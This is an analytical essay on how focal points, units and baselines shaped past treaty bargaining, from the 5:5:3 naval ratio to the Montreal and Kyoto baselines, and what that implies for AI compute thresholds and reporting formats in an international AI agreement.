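Some focal points, like a river between two armies, exist before the bargaining starts, while others have to be created. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast called the second kind constructed focal points. Their main example was Cassis de Dijon, a European Court of Justice case about a blackcurrant liqueur.

Germany had kept out the French liqueur Cassis de Dijon because it contained less alcohol than German law required. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany and set out the principle of mutual recognition, under which a product lawfully sold in one member state can generally be sold in the others. Governments could instead have tried to agree on common rules for each product, but that was daunting. As Garrett notes in *International cooperation and institutional choice* (1992), Germany alone had over 20,000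 product standards and Britain had over 12,000.

Garrett and Weingast argued that European governments could have opened their markets in several ways, all better than leaving the barriers up. The governments' common interest did not determine which one to choose. A ruling by the European Court of Justice singled out mutual recognition, and governments later built the single market around it.

Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier, also political scientists, object that mutual recognition emerged from the political fight after the ruling. The fight began when the European Commission, the Community's executive, turned a judgment about one drink into a general policy, which provoked governments and industries. If they are right, the ruling helped the Commission campaign for its policy, but governments did not converge on mutual recognition simply because it stood out.

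Another explanation, which needs no focal point, is that voting rules can protect a court's choice, as Brewster shows in *Calling the Tune or Following the Lead*. Five governments might prefer levels of European integration of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale of 10. If the Council of Ministers, where the governments meet, needs unanimity, it will adopt 2, because the most reluctant government can veto anything higher. The Court decides by majority, so if its judges share their governments' views, it will choose 5. The Council then cannot undo the decision, because the governments at 7 and 9 would veto a lower level and those at 2 and 4 would veto a higher one. National courts also apply the Court's rulings themselves, which makes the rulings harder for a government to ignore.

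Even so, the Court could not choose whatever it liked. Garrett, Kelemen and Schulz, in *The European Court of Justice, National Governments, and Legal Integration*, note that governments can evade a ruling, pass new legislation or rewrite the treaties. They expected a government to be less likely to comply when a ruling harmed it more at home, and the Court to take this into account. They found broad support for these predictions in controversial cases on farm imports, pensions and government liability, but did not consider the evidence conclusive.

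An AI treaty would probably have no court like the European Court of Justice, with vetoes to protect its rulings and national judges to apply them. The Cassis case is therefore weak evidence that an international body could settle a dispute over AI standards just by naming a solution. Tom Ginsburg and McAdams argue, however, that a court with no power to enforce its rulings can still succeed when two states each want more than the other will concede but both want to avoid a clash. After the court rules, each state expects the other to insist on the ruling, so holding out for more becomes riskier. A ruling would not have this effect on a state that is content to have no agreement.

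### Rival points, power and cheating

Negotiators who understand focal points will try to create favorable ones. Schelling thought that much of a bargainer's skill goes into this before formal talks begin. A committee that calls its contributions "taxes" will think of different precedents from one that calls them "dues", and a committee given national-income figures will tend to divide costs by income. A party that dislikes the obvious outcome can make it less obvious by adding extra definitions and data, much as the details about family size drew attention away from the incomes in the tax game.

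An extreme proposal may also help a moderate one succeed. *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2015) found that people were more likely to settle on an equal split when it lay between two unequal ones than when there was only one unequal alternative. A state that wants a moderate standard might therefore benefit from having an ally propose a very strict one, provided that its rival prefers a standard looser than the moderate one.

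Two fair-sounding principles can conflict. In an experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, two players could share £10 if they pooled four aces. When each held two aces, 95% asked for £5. When one held three and the other one, some players thought the split should reflect how many aces each player held, while others still wanted an even split. Among those with one ace, 48% asked for £5 and 33% for £2.50. Among those with three, 52% asked for £5, but 24% asked for £6 and 12% for £7.50. Anyone with three aces who asked for more than £5 got nothing if the other player asked for half.

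Negotiators of an AI agreement could easily run into this problem. Two obvious rules are to apply the same test to every company or to place the same burden on every country. If each side insists on a different rule, having two focal points may be no better than having none.

It is also hard to tell whether a focal point or power settled a bargain. Governments may have accepted the 1% formula for UNRRA because it was simple and round, or because the United States, the largest contributor, had proposed it. Schelling acknowledged the American preference but thought it might strengthen the example as much as weaken it. He believed that a focal point can give one side bargaining power as well as reflect the power it already has. Historical cases rarely let us separate the effect of a focal point from that of power. The disc experiments do, because the players had equal power and differed only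 in where the discs lay. The discs' position had a real but fairly small effect. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that when a strong state gets its way on a standard, its power was the main reason.

A focal point also cannot stop cheating by itself. In the 90-second experiment, an agreement became binding once both players ticked a box, but states can break their agreements. A clear line makes violations easier to recognise, because an army that crosses a river cannot claim that it misread the map. But somebody still has to detect the violation and respond. Clear terms may also make bargaining harder if they make the deal more durable, since in Fearon's model states hold out longer over an agreement they expect to last.

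### Do AI red lines have a natural stopping place?

Some people doubt that any red line for AI, meaning a limit that no developer may cross, would stand out enough for governments to agree on it. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, a forum post, argues that a complete ban on building smarter-than-human AI has a natural stopping place that most milder rules lack. People can repeat "shut it all down" without distorting it. A ban that applies only if models show signs of deception leaves room to argue over what counts as a sign, and companies will push for the version that suits them. A limit on training compute has a similar weakness, because nobody can say why it should be one number rather than another.

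A reader of the post replied that focal points usually emerge when an idea spreads and people start to coordinate on it without much reflection. People seldom design one first and then gather around it. If so, it would be hard to create a red line deliberately, though a well-placed court or mediator may sometimes succeed.

Some supporters of red lines accept that the numbers would be arbitrary but don't think it matters. They argue that limits on the yearly chance of a catastrophe at a nuclear plant are arbitrary too. The limit could have been 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and what counts is that the industry has one. But a national regulator can impose its limit on companies, while the United States and China have no regulator above them to do the same.

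Schelling's reasoning partly supports both a ban and a threshold. Zero stands out from every other number, which helps the case for a ban. But a ban on AI that is "smarter than human" also needs a definition of that phrase, and a government that expects to win the race may prefer no deal to a ban. A threshold is easier to accept because negotiators can set it at a level that leaves both sides better off. But round numbers don't stand out much from one another, so a threshold would need something else to distinguish it, such as an earlier law that already uses it or a proposal from a mediator whom both sides take seriously.

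## How units and baselines divided the burden in earlier treaties

Negotiators in other fields have also had to settle on one limit among many possible ones. They usually started by agreeing on what to count and from which date. These choices can shift the burden from one country to another before anyone has proposed a limit, even though they look technical.

A baseline is the starting level or year from which each party's obligations count. Suppose country A used 100 tonnes of a harmful chemical in 1986 and 60 tonnes in 1990, while country B's use rose from 40 tonnes to 60. In 1990 they agree to halve their use. If they count from 1986, A may use 50 tonnes and B only 20. If they count from 1990, each may use 30. Both rules require a 50% cut from the baseline, but A would argue for 1986 and B for 1990. A cap on each country's AI compute, set as a percentage of what it had in a given year,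 would divide the burden in the same way.

### Battleships and the 5:5:3 ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading into an expensive race to build battleships. At the Washington conference in November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building and limit each fleet in proportion to its existing strength. Hughes measured strength by the tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. He also wanted to count unfinished ships by how complete they were, which helped the United States because it was building many. On his figures, the American, British and Japanese fleets stood at roughly 5:5:3.

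Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage, not 60%. Its naval planners had long considered 70% the minimum they needed to defend the western Pacific, and an appeal to existing strength did not change their minds. Japan accepted 60% only in return for concessions. The three powers promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. To balance it, the United States could finish two more ships and Britain could build two. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions, so Hughes knew that Japan would accept 60% if he held firm.

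The final limits appear in the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

| | Capital ships (tons) | Share of US limit | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Share of US limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 | 60% |
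| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 44% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 44% |

The carrier limits are better evidence for a focal point than the battleship limits. Carriers were so new that the treaty classed every existing one as experimental, and negotiators had no established fleets from which to derive a ratio. Japan's limit was still exactly 60% of the American and British limits. The simplest explanation is that the negotiators had just settled on 5:5:3 for battleships and saw no reason to reopen it. France and Italy, however, got a larger share of carrier tonnage than of battleship tonnage.

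The negotiators also had to define a ton. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and it mattered whether that included fuel. Suppose an American ship needed 5,000 tons of fuel to cross the Pacific, while an Italian ship needed 2,000 tons for the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, American designers would have 30,000 tons left for hull, engines, guns and armour, and the Italians would have 33,000.

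The powers compromised on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. This removed much of the disadvantage for long-range fleets, but not all of it, because a ship that carries more fuel needs a bigger hull to hold it. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, the American ship would still have been weaker than its Italian counterpart, but the fight would have been much more even.

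Ships already in service kept the tonnage figures their own navies had assigned them. The new definition therefore applied only to future ships and did not change the ratio the powers had just agreed.

The ratio lasted less than fifteen years. When the powers met in London in 1930 to limit smaller warships, they had to bargain over each type. Japan got about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in destroyers and equality in submarines. Many Japanese officers resented even these terms. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Some navies had been cheating on tonnage, and Naval Gazing calls Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers probably the worst offenders.

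The naval powers could still agree on how to measure a ship's tonnage after they had stopped agreeing on the ratio between their fleets. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed another treaty in London, which limited the size of individual ships but no longer the size of whole fleets. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, defines the standard displacement of a surface ship in the same words as the Washington treaty.

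### CFCs and the 1986 baseline

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. When governments met in Geneva in December 1986 to negotiate limits on them, they disagreed about what to limit. The UN Environment Programme's record of the talks, *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986), describes several rival units.

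The European Community proposed a cap on production, possibly at 1986 levels. The United States preferred to limit "adjusted production", a country's production plus its imports, minus its exports and anything it destroyed. Canada suggested national limits on emissions, weighted 75% by gross national product and 25% by population.

Each unit placed the burden on different countries. European companies exported a lot of CFCs, and a production cap would have protected their position, because countries without factories could not have started making their own. One delegate warned that the cap would create a monopoly for current producers. The American unit counted exports against the country that used the chemicals. Canada's formula would have given rich countries higher limits, and an expert from a developing country called it discriminatory.

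By April 1987 the Community had offered to control imports as well as production, but it still argued that CFCs that were never produced could not escape into the air, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). The governments settled the dispute by using both units. The Montreal Protocol, which they signed that September, limits each country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports.

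They adopted another American proposal, to weight each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. The original treaty gives CFC-12 a weight of 1.0 and CFC-113, a solvent, a weight of 0.8 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Here is how the sum works for an imaginary country, in thousands of tonnes.

| | CFC-12 | CFC-113 |
|---|---|---|
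| Production | 60 | 20 |
| Imports | 0 | 10 |
| Exports | 10 | 0 |
| Consumption | 50 | 30 |
| Weight | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Weighted consumption | 50 | 24 |

The country's weighted consumption is 74. If it has to halve that to 37, it can choose which chemical to cut. It could keep all its CFC-113, which counts as 24, and have 13 left for CFC-12. Without the weights, it would have to halve a total of 80 to 40, and keeping all its CFC-113 would use 30 of that, leaving only 10 for CFC-12. The weights therefore made the cut slightly easier for countries that relied on CFC-113, such as Japan, whose electronics makers used it to clean components.

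This freedom was limited because the treaty put halons, which are used in fire extinguishers and had weights of 3 to 10, in a separate group. A country could not make up for using too much halon by cutting its CFCs. The weights were also open to dispute. The treaty describes them as estimates, and governments still had to determine the figure for one halon at the first meeting of the parties in 1989 (UNEP 1989).

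The governments agreed on 1986 as the baseline much more easily than they agreed on the unit. Both the Americans and the Europeans proposed it in April 1987, and a UNEP paper for the talks assumed 1986 "or another similar level" while the list of chemicals and the timetable were still undecided. The year was recent enough for governments to have data, and because it was already over, companies could not produce more to get a bigger quota.

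With the baseline year agreed, the negotiators still had to decide how deep to cut. The United States had spoken of eventual cuts of up to 95%, while the Community said an automatic cut of 20% was the most that enough countries would accept. The treaty froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels, then required a 20% cut from July 1993 and a 50% cut from July 1998. The same percentages applied to every industrialised country.

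The Montreal Protocol made exceptions for some countries. Countries with CFC factories under construction could add the planned output to their 1986 baseline if their national legislation had provided for it before 1987. This clause suited the Soviet Union, which had written new factories into its five-year plan. The European Community's members could meet their consumption limits jointly, so one could use more if another used less.

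Developing countries objected to the baseline more fundamentally, because they had used few CFCs in 1986 and a cut from that level would have held them to a small share for good. Argentina's delegate pointed out that industrialised countries used several times as much per person and had caused more than 80% of the pollution. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to make the cuts if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person. A country of 100 million people could therefore use up to 30,000 weighted tonnes a year during that time. Its later cuts would count from the lower of its average consumption in 1995–97 and 0.3 kilograms per person.

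The unit and the baseline were not enough to bring in China and India, which had the most people and planned to make far more refrigerators. They joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, which gave outsiders another reason to join.

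Governments kept 1986 as the baseline when they negotiated deeper cuts. The European position in June 1990, which a British minister set out in Hansard (1990), was a 50% cut from 1986 levels by 1991–92, 85% by 1995–96 and a complete phase-out before 2000. A country's allowance is its baseline multiplied by the share it may still use, so the baseline matters less with each cut and not at all once the phase-out is complete.

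### Greenhouse gases and the 1990 baseline

Climate negotiators could not aim for zero in the 1990s, so their baseline mattered more. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, limited industrialised countries' emissions for 2008–2012. It put six gases on one scale by converting each into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect, much as the Montreal Protocol had weighted CFCs. Most of the proposals used 1990 as the baseline, as the 1992 climate convention had.

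Japan tried to introduce 1995 as an alternative to the 1990 baseline. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, resisted because 1990 was one of the few points on which almost everyone agreed, and he feared that changing it would open a new debate. The 1990 baseline worked much like a Schelling focal point, since nobody had to show that it was fair.

But 1990 was a very favorable baseline for some countries. The table shows how much each party still had to cut shortly after the Kyoto conference, based on emissions data from *Greenhouse gas reductions in Germany and the UK* (Eichhammer, Boede and colleagues, 2001). For Germany and Britain, it uses the targets the EU gave them in 1998.

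| | Target, counted from 1990 | Change in emissions, 1990–1998 | Same target, counted from 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −21% | −16% | −6% |
| Britain | −12.5% | −8% | −5% |
| EU as a whole | −8% | −2% | −6% |
| Japan (1997 data) | −6% | +10% | −14% |
| United States | −7% | +11% | −16% |

The American target was more than twice as strict as Germany's when measured from 1998, although Germany's target looks three times as strict as the American one.

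Germany's emissions had fallen partly because East German industry collapsed after reunification. Carbon dioxide emissions fell by 43% in the east between 1990 and 1995 but hardly changed in the west. Britain had opened its energy markets to competition, and its power companies switched from coal to gas. Eichhammer and colleagues estimate that these special circumstances explain about half of each country's reductions between 1990 and 2000. Environmental policies explain most of the rest.

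Other EU members shared in this luck because the EU could meet its 8% target jointly. Under the internal deal of June 1998, Luxembourg had to cut its emissions by 28%, while Portugal could increase them by 27% (Depledge 2022, *The "top-down" Kyoto Protocol*).

Russia and Ukraine gained the most. The Kyoto Protocol only required them to keep their emissions at 1990 levels, but their economies had shrunk so much since then that they were unlikely to come close to that limit. They would also be able to sell their unused allowances. *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001) estimated in its central scenario that the two countries would have a surplus of more than a billion tonnes of carbon, worth between $22 billion and $170 billion. Critics called this surplus "hot air" because selling it would let buyers emit more without anyone having tried to emit less.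 The estimated value depended heavily on American demand. In that scenario, North America accounted for about two-thirds of the emissions that Western countries would have to offset or avoid, but the United States rejected the protocol in 2001.

Four other countries, Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania, could count from years before 1990, when their emissions had been 15% to 17% higher. Negotiators kept adjusting the baseline until the end. Japan and others had been replacing CFCs with HFCs, a family of greenhouse gases, so their HFC emissions had grown since 1990. The United States proposed a 1995 baseline for HFCs and two other kinds of industrial gas. Norway objected because it would have received no credit for its early cuts in these gases. In the end, each country could choose between 1990 and 1995 for them. At the final meeting, Australia handed the chairman a sentence that let some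 countries add emissions from clearing land to their 1990 baselines. He read it out, and nobody objected. West Coast Environmental Law, a Canadian group, warned that Australia might gain a large surplus from the treaty's land-use rules.

Governments agreed far less readily on how much each should cut. Several wanted a formula, but they tended to propose ones that suited them. Australia's formula would have given weaker targets to countries with growing populations and exports that depended on fossil fuels. Norway, which gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower, wanted countries with a high share of renewable energy to get weaker targets. The countries that supported a formula could not merge their proposals into one text.

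Two days before the talks ended, Estrada gave up on a formula and wrote down a number for each country. He put the EU at −8%, roughly halfway between its own proposal of −15% and the American proposal of no change from 1990. He gave the United States −5% and Japan −4.5%. Ministers and delegates then came to argue with him. On the last night, they brought their final numbers to the podium one by one, and the secretariat typed them in. The United States had gone to −7% and Japan to −6%, while Russia and Ukraine had moved from −5% to zero.

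Of 41 parties, 32 ended up with the number Estrada had given them. This resembles Schelling's experiment in which strangers accepted a mediator's split of $16. But Estrada had based his list on what countries had already offered and what he had heard about their latest positions, so part of his success came from guessing well. The EU's fifteen members, which shared one number, also make up nearly half of the 32. Depledge argues that describing the Kyoto targets as imposed from above is misleading, since governments accepted their own numbers.

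### Nuclear tests and the 150-kiloton limit

In these three cases, governments could roughly trust the measurements once they had agreed on a unit. The United States and the Soviet Union could not do so when they tried to limit nuclear tests, because each had to measure explosions on the other's territory from far away.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to decide whether a ban on nuclear tests could be policed. Underground explosions were hard to identify because they shake the earth much as small earthquakes do. The conference concluded that about 180 monitoring posts could identify most underground explosions of five kilotons (the energy of 5,000 tons of TNT) or more. Inspectors would need to visit the sites of events that the posts could not identify.

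The agreement held for only a few months. The United States ran more underground tests that autumn and concluded from them that the proposed network would miss much larger explosions than the scientists had thought. When American diplomats presented these findings in January 1959, the Soviets refused to reopen a question they considered settled. Weaker detection would have meant more inspections on Soviet soil, so the two sides were now bargaining over the science.

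In 1960 the United States proposed banning only those underground tests that registered at least 4.75 on the seismic scale. This avoided the argument about how large an explosion had to be before anyone could identify it, but left open the number of inspections. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven a year and the Soviets were offering three. They did not settle on the midpoint of five, and they also disagreed about what inspectors would be allowed to do. The partial ban they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

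In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was the same for both countries, so neither needed a baseline, and both could continue most of their testing. Neither country later demanded a different number, but the treaty still did not enter into force until December 1990.

Much of the delay came from a dispute over measurement. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from the strength of its seismic waves, but the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries those waves better than the rock beneath the American site in Nevada. If a tenfold larger explosion raises the magnitude by 0.8, and the Kazakh rock adds 0.4 to any reading, then using the Nevada scale would overestimate Soviet explosions by a factor of about three. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like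 an illegal one of about 470. During the 1980s the US government said the Soviets had probably broken the limit, but many American seismologists thought it had not corrected enough for the difference in rock.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other measure one of its nuclear tests from close by. American and Soviet scientists worked together in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. They compared seismic readings with measurements of how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. In 1990 the two governments signed new rules that allowed such measurements for larger tests, and both then ratified the treaty. The experiment gave them a way to check compliance with the limit without trusting either side's seismologists. Much better relations between the two countries also helped.

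### Did the unit settle the division?

None of these units fully determined how the burden was divided. Montreal's came closest, at least among industrialised countries. They all had to make the same percentage cuts, so the choice of baseline largely decided how much each could use. At Kyoto each country negotiated its own percentage, so a government that disliked the 1990 baseline could ask for a weaker target instead. The baseline then did little more than give governments a common way to state their offers.

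A shared unit is still useful because countries need one to demand comparable targets. The EU insisted that the United States and Japan, its main economic competitors, take targets comparable to its own, according to India Environment Portal's *High anxiety*, a report from the conference. But a shared unit can also mislead. The final targets of 8% for the EU, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan looked comparable, even though the United States had much further to go than the EU.

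The cases also suggest that early choices are hard to undo. Governments kept the Washington ton, the 1986 baseline and the 1990 baseline through later rounds of bargaining, although they made exceptions or changed the limits. A state therefore has good reason to fight over a unit when it can see who will benefit from it.

Power and side payments also did much to secure agreement, so states could accept a number without believing it was fair. Japan accepted 60% in exchange for a freeze on Pacific bases, and China and India joined the Montreal Protocol once there was money to help them comply.

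All four cases also ended in a treaty, so they may make units and baselines look more helpful than they are. If failed talks had equally clear units, clear units do not explain why these four succeeded. At least one failed negotiation did have them. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit cruisers, which the Washington treaty had left without a cap on total tonnage. They had a shared definition of a ton and the 5:5:3 ratio as a precedent. The talks collapsed because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer and larger ones.

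START II never entered into force, even though the United States and Russia had an agreed way to count their nuclear forces and already inspected each other's under START I, the treaty it was meant to follow. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) attributes this to disagreements between the two countries. The paper also reports that the United States rejected a proposed way to verify the ban on biological weapons because it could have exposed companies' confidential information. AI companies would have the same objection to a reporting rule that revealed how they train their models, even if negotiators had defined its units clearly.

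## Compute thresholds and reporting formats as focal points

Training compute is an obvious unit for an AI agreement because developers can estimate it before they train a model, and outsiders can roughly check the figure by counting chips. But negotiators would first have to agree on what to count, and that choice can determine whose models the agreement covers.

### How to count training compute

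For most language models, a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

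A model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) that learns from 13.5 trillion tokens (1.35 × 10¹³) therefore needs

6 × 10¹² × 1.35 × 10¹³ = 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is just under 10²⁶, a threshold that several laws use. But developers usually keep training a model after this first stage, for instance to make it follow instructions or reason through problems. If the later training adds 30%, or 2.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is about 1.05 × 10²⁶. The model therefore exceeds the threshold only if the rule counts both stages.

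American officials have answered this question differently. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft federal law that Obernolte and Trahan (2026) put forward in June, counts the original training run and all later fine-tuning, so it would cover our model. An export rule of January 2025 was more lenient towards companies that built on someone else's open model, whose parameters anyone can download. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the extra training mattered only if it exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. A quarter of our total is 2.63 × 10²⁵, so the extra 2.43 × 10²⁵ would not have been enough. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

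Other counting rules would favor some states over others. A state whose companies train small models on the answers of a rival's much larger ones would oppose counting the larger models' compute as well. The leading state, whose companies run the most experiments, would want failed and experimental runs left out. Many models, including DeepSeek's, use only some of their parameters for each token. If our model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its first stage would take only 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a rule that multiplied by all the parameters would overstate this tenfold. Chips can also work faster with less precise numbers, so negotiators might weight operations by precision, much as the Montreal Protocol weighted chemicals by the ozone they destroy.

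### The thresholds governments have chosen

| Rule | Training compute | Main duties above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Signed in 2025 |
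| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶, plus other criteria | Manage risks, respond to incidents | In force |
| US federal draft | More than 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, accept independent audits | Draft |
| China's TC260 framework, version 1.0 | "A certain threshold" | Register the system | Non-binding |

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from a 2023 US executive order. The next administration rescinded the order, but American lawmakers kept using the number. South Korea's government cited it when explaining its own threshold, which took effect in January 2026. A focal point might spread this way, with each government adopting a number because another had already used it. But these governments were writing their own laws, not bargaining with a rival. South Korea also gave up little, since its companies had probably trained few if any models that large.

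The Korean threshold also covers fewer models than its compute figure alone would, because a model must meet every criterion in the decree, including the use of state-of-the-art technology, according to *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* by the law firm ZwillGen. ZwillGen gives the compute figure in operations per second, which is a rate, while Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* correctly describes it as a cumulative total. The same mistake in a treaty could cause serious problems.

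To be covered by the American draft, a developer and its affiliates must also have had more than $50 million in combined revenue the year before. The draft may never become law, since many observers thought it unlikely to pass the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

China is the most important gap in the use of compute thresholds. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from TC260, the committee that drafts many of China's AI standards, recommended registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reached a threshold, but it gave no number. Version 2.0 grades risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). A draft standard of July 2026 assigns applications to five levels based on the likelihood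 and severity of harm (China Briefing, *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*). In October, China proposed export controls on top-ranked foundation models (DIGITIMES, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026). A ranking always covers the leading models, however much compute they used, so Chinese officials may not see compute as the natural way to decide which models to regulate.

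### Could 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ be an international anchor?

The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, argues that governments are already converging on a band between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the proposal, set out in GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), the band would apply only to models that are also far more capable than earlier ones. Governments would review it as algorithms improved and use it only against four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control.

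The evidence for convergence is weaker than the article suggests. It counts the TC260 framework as having a tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither the text of version 1.0 nor Sheehan and Singer's account of version 2.0 gives that figure. TC260 released version 3.0 only in September 2026, two months after the article appeared (Wagner and Lindblad, *AI Safety in China*). The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the bottom of the band. Our model used 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its first stage alone, which is already well above the EU's threshold.

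A band also leaves the two sides to bargain over the exact threshold, which a focal point is supposed to settle. Suppose the leader's companies train models with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower's with 5 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁶ would cover only the leader's models, while one of 10²⁷ would cover neither side's, so the leader would argue for the top of the band and the follower for the bottom. Requiring a model to be unusually capable would start another dispute, over how to test capability.

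The lower end of the range of compute thresholds is a more natural focal point, because several laws already use it. That might be enough for an agreement that imposes only light obligations, provided China accepted a threshold that originated in the United States.

### Reporting above a threshold or banning training above it

An agreement can require developers to report training runs above a threshold, or it can ban those runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, wants a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the American threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Developers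 could keep using existing models, including those above the limit, but could train them further with no more than 10²³ FLOP.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limit is so low. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as compute grows, but they cannot reliably infer dangerous abilities from this. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore wants to stop well short of the danger instead of guessing where it begins. MIRI also expected a treaty to take a year or two to come into effect, by which time developers could do more with 10²⁴ FLOP.

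A low limit is harder to police because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips is much harder to notice than one of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips. MIRI accepted this disadvantage because it thought setting the limit too high would be more dangerous.

The two kinds of threshold would also place costs on different states.

| | Reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Its companies file most of the reports and reveal the most | It gives up more advanced models, and its planned data centres lose value |
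| **Follower** | It pays little until its own models cross the threshold | It gives up training models to match the leader's |
| **State without frontier firms** | It pays almost nothing | It waits longer for better models, and its universities and start-ups face the limit too |

MIRI estimated that a 10²⁴ FLOP training run costs about a million dollars, so the ban would affect many organisations that are far from the frontier. It would have been illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. But a Chinese negotiator would surely point out that existing models would remain legal, so American companies could keep using stronger models than newcomers would be allowed to train.

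In Fearon's terms, bargaining and enforcement are both harder for a ban than for a reporting requirement. Under a ban, the two sides have more to gain from holding out for a favourable limit, and a state that cheats might gain a decisive advantage, whereas a state that hides a report mostly keeps information secret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes an intermediate treaty that would require rigorous oversight of development above a compute threshold, with audits of models, security and company governance.

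Experts seem more comfortable with a threshold that triggers scrutiny. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed that compute alone should not be used to decide whether a model's risk is unacceptable (1.20). They agreed less strongly that it should be used to pick out models for further study (0.68), and tended to oppose a single compute threshold (−0.53). They were most divided on whether some thresholds should be based on compute.

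Sectors disagreed most about using compute to select models for scrutiny. Respondents from companies, which would have to file the reports, leaned slightly against this (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79). The survey is weak evidence of what the Chinese government might accept, because nearly two-thirds of those who gave their location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada.

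### What goes into a reporting format

Existing options for a reporting format include the EU's model documentation form and the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework. The EU form is part of a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. The G7 framework is a questionnaire run by the OECD.

| Field | EU documentation form | G7 Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|
| **What is counted** | A model's size, design, training data, compute and energy use | A company's practices for managing risk, described in prose |
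| **Precision** | Numerical estimates, such as compute in FLOP | Few figures |
| **Confidentiality** | Regulators must protect trade secrets | Answers are public |
| **Who receives it** | The EU's AI Office, national regulators and companies that build on the model | Anyone who visits the OECD's website |
| **Deadline** | Ready when the model goes on sale, then kept up to date | Regular updates, not tied to a particular model |

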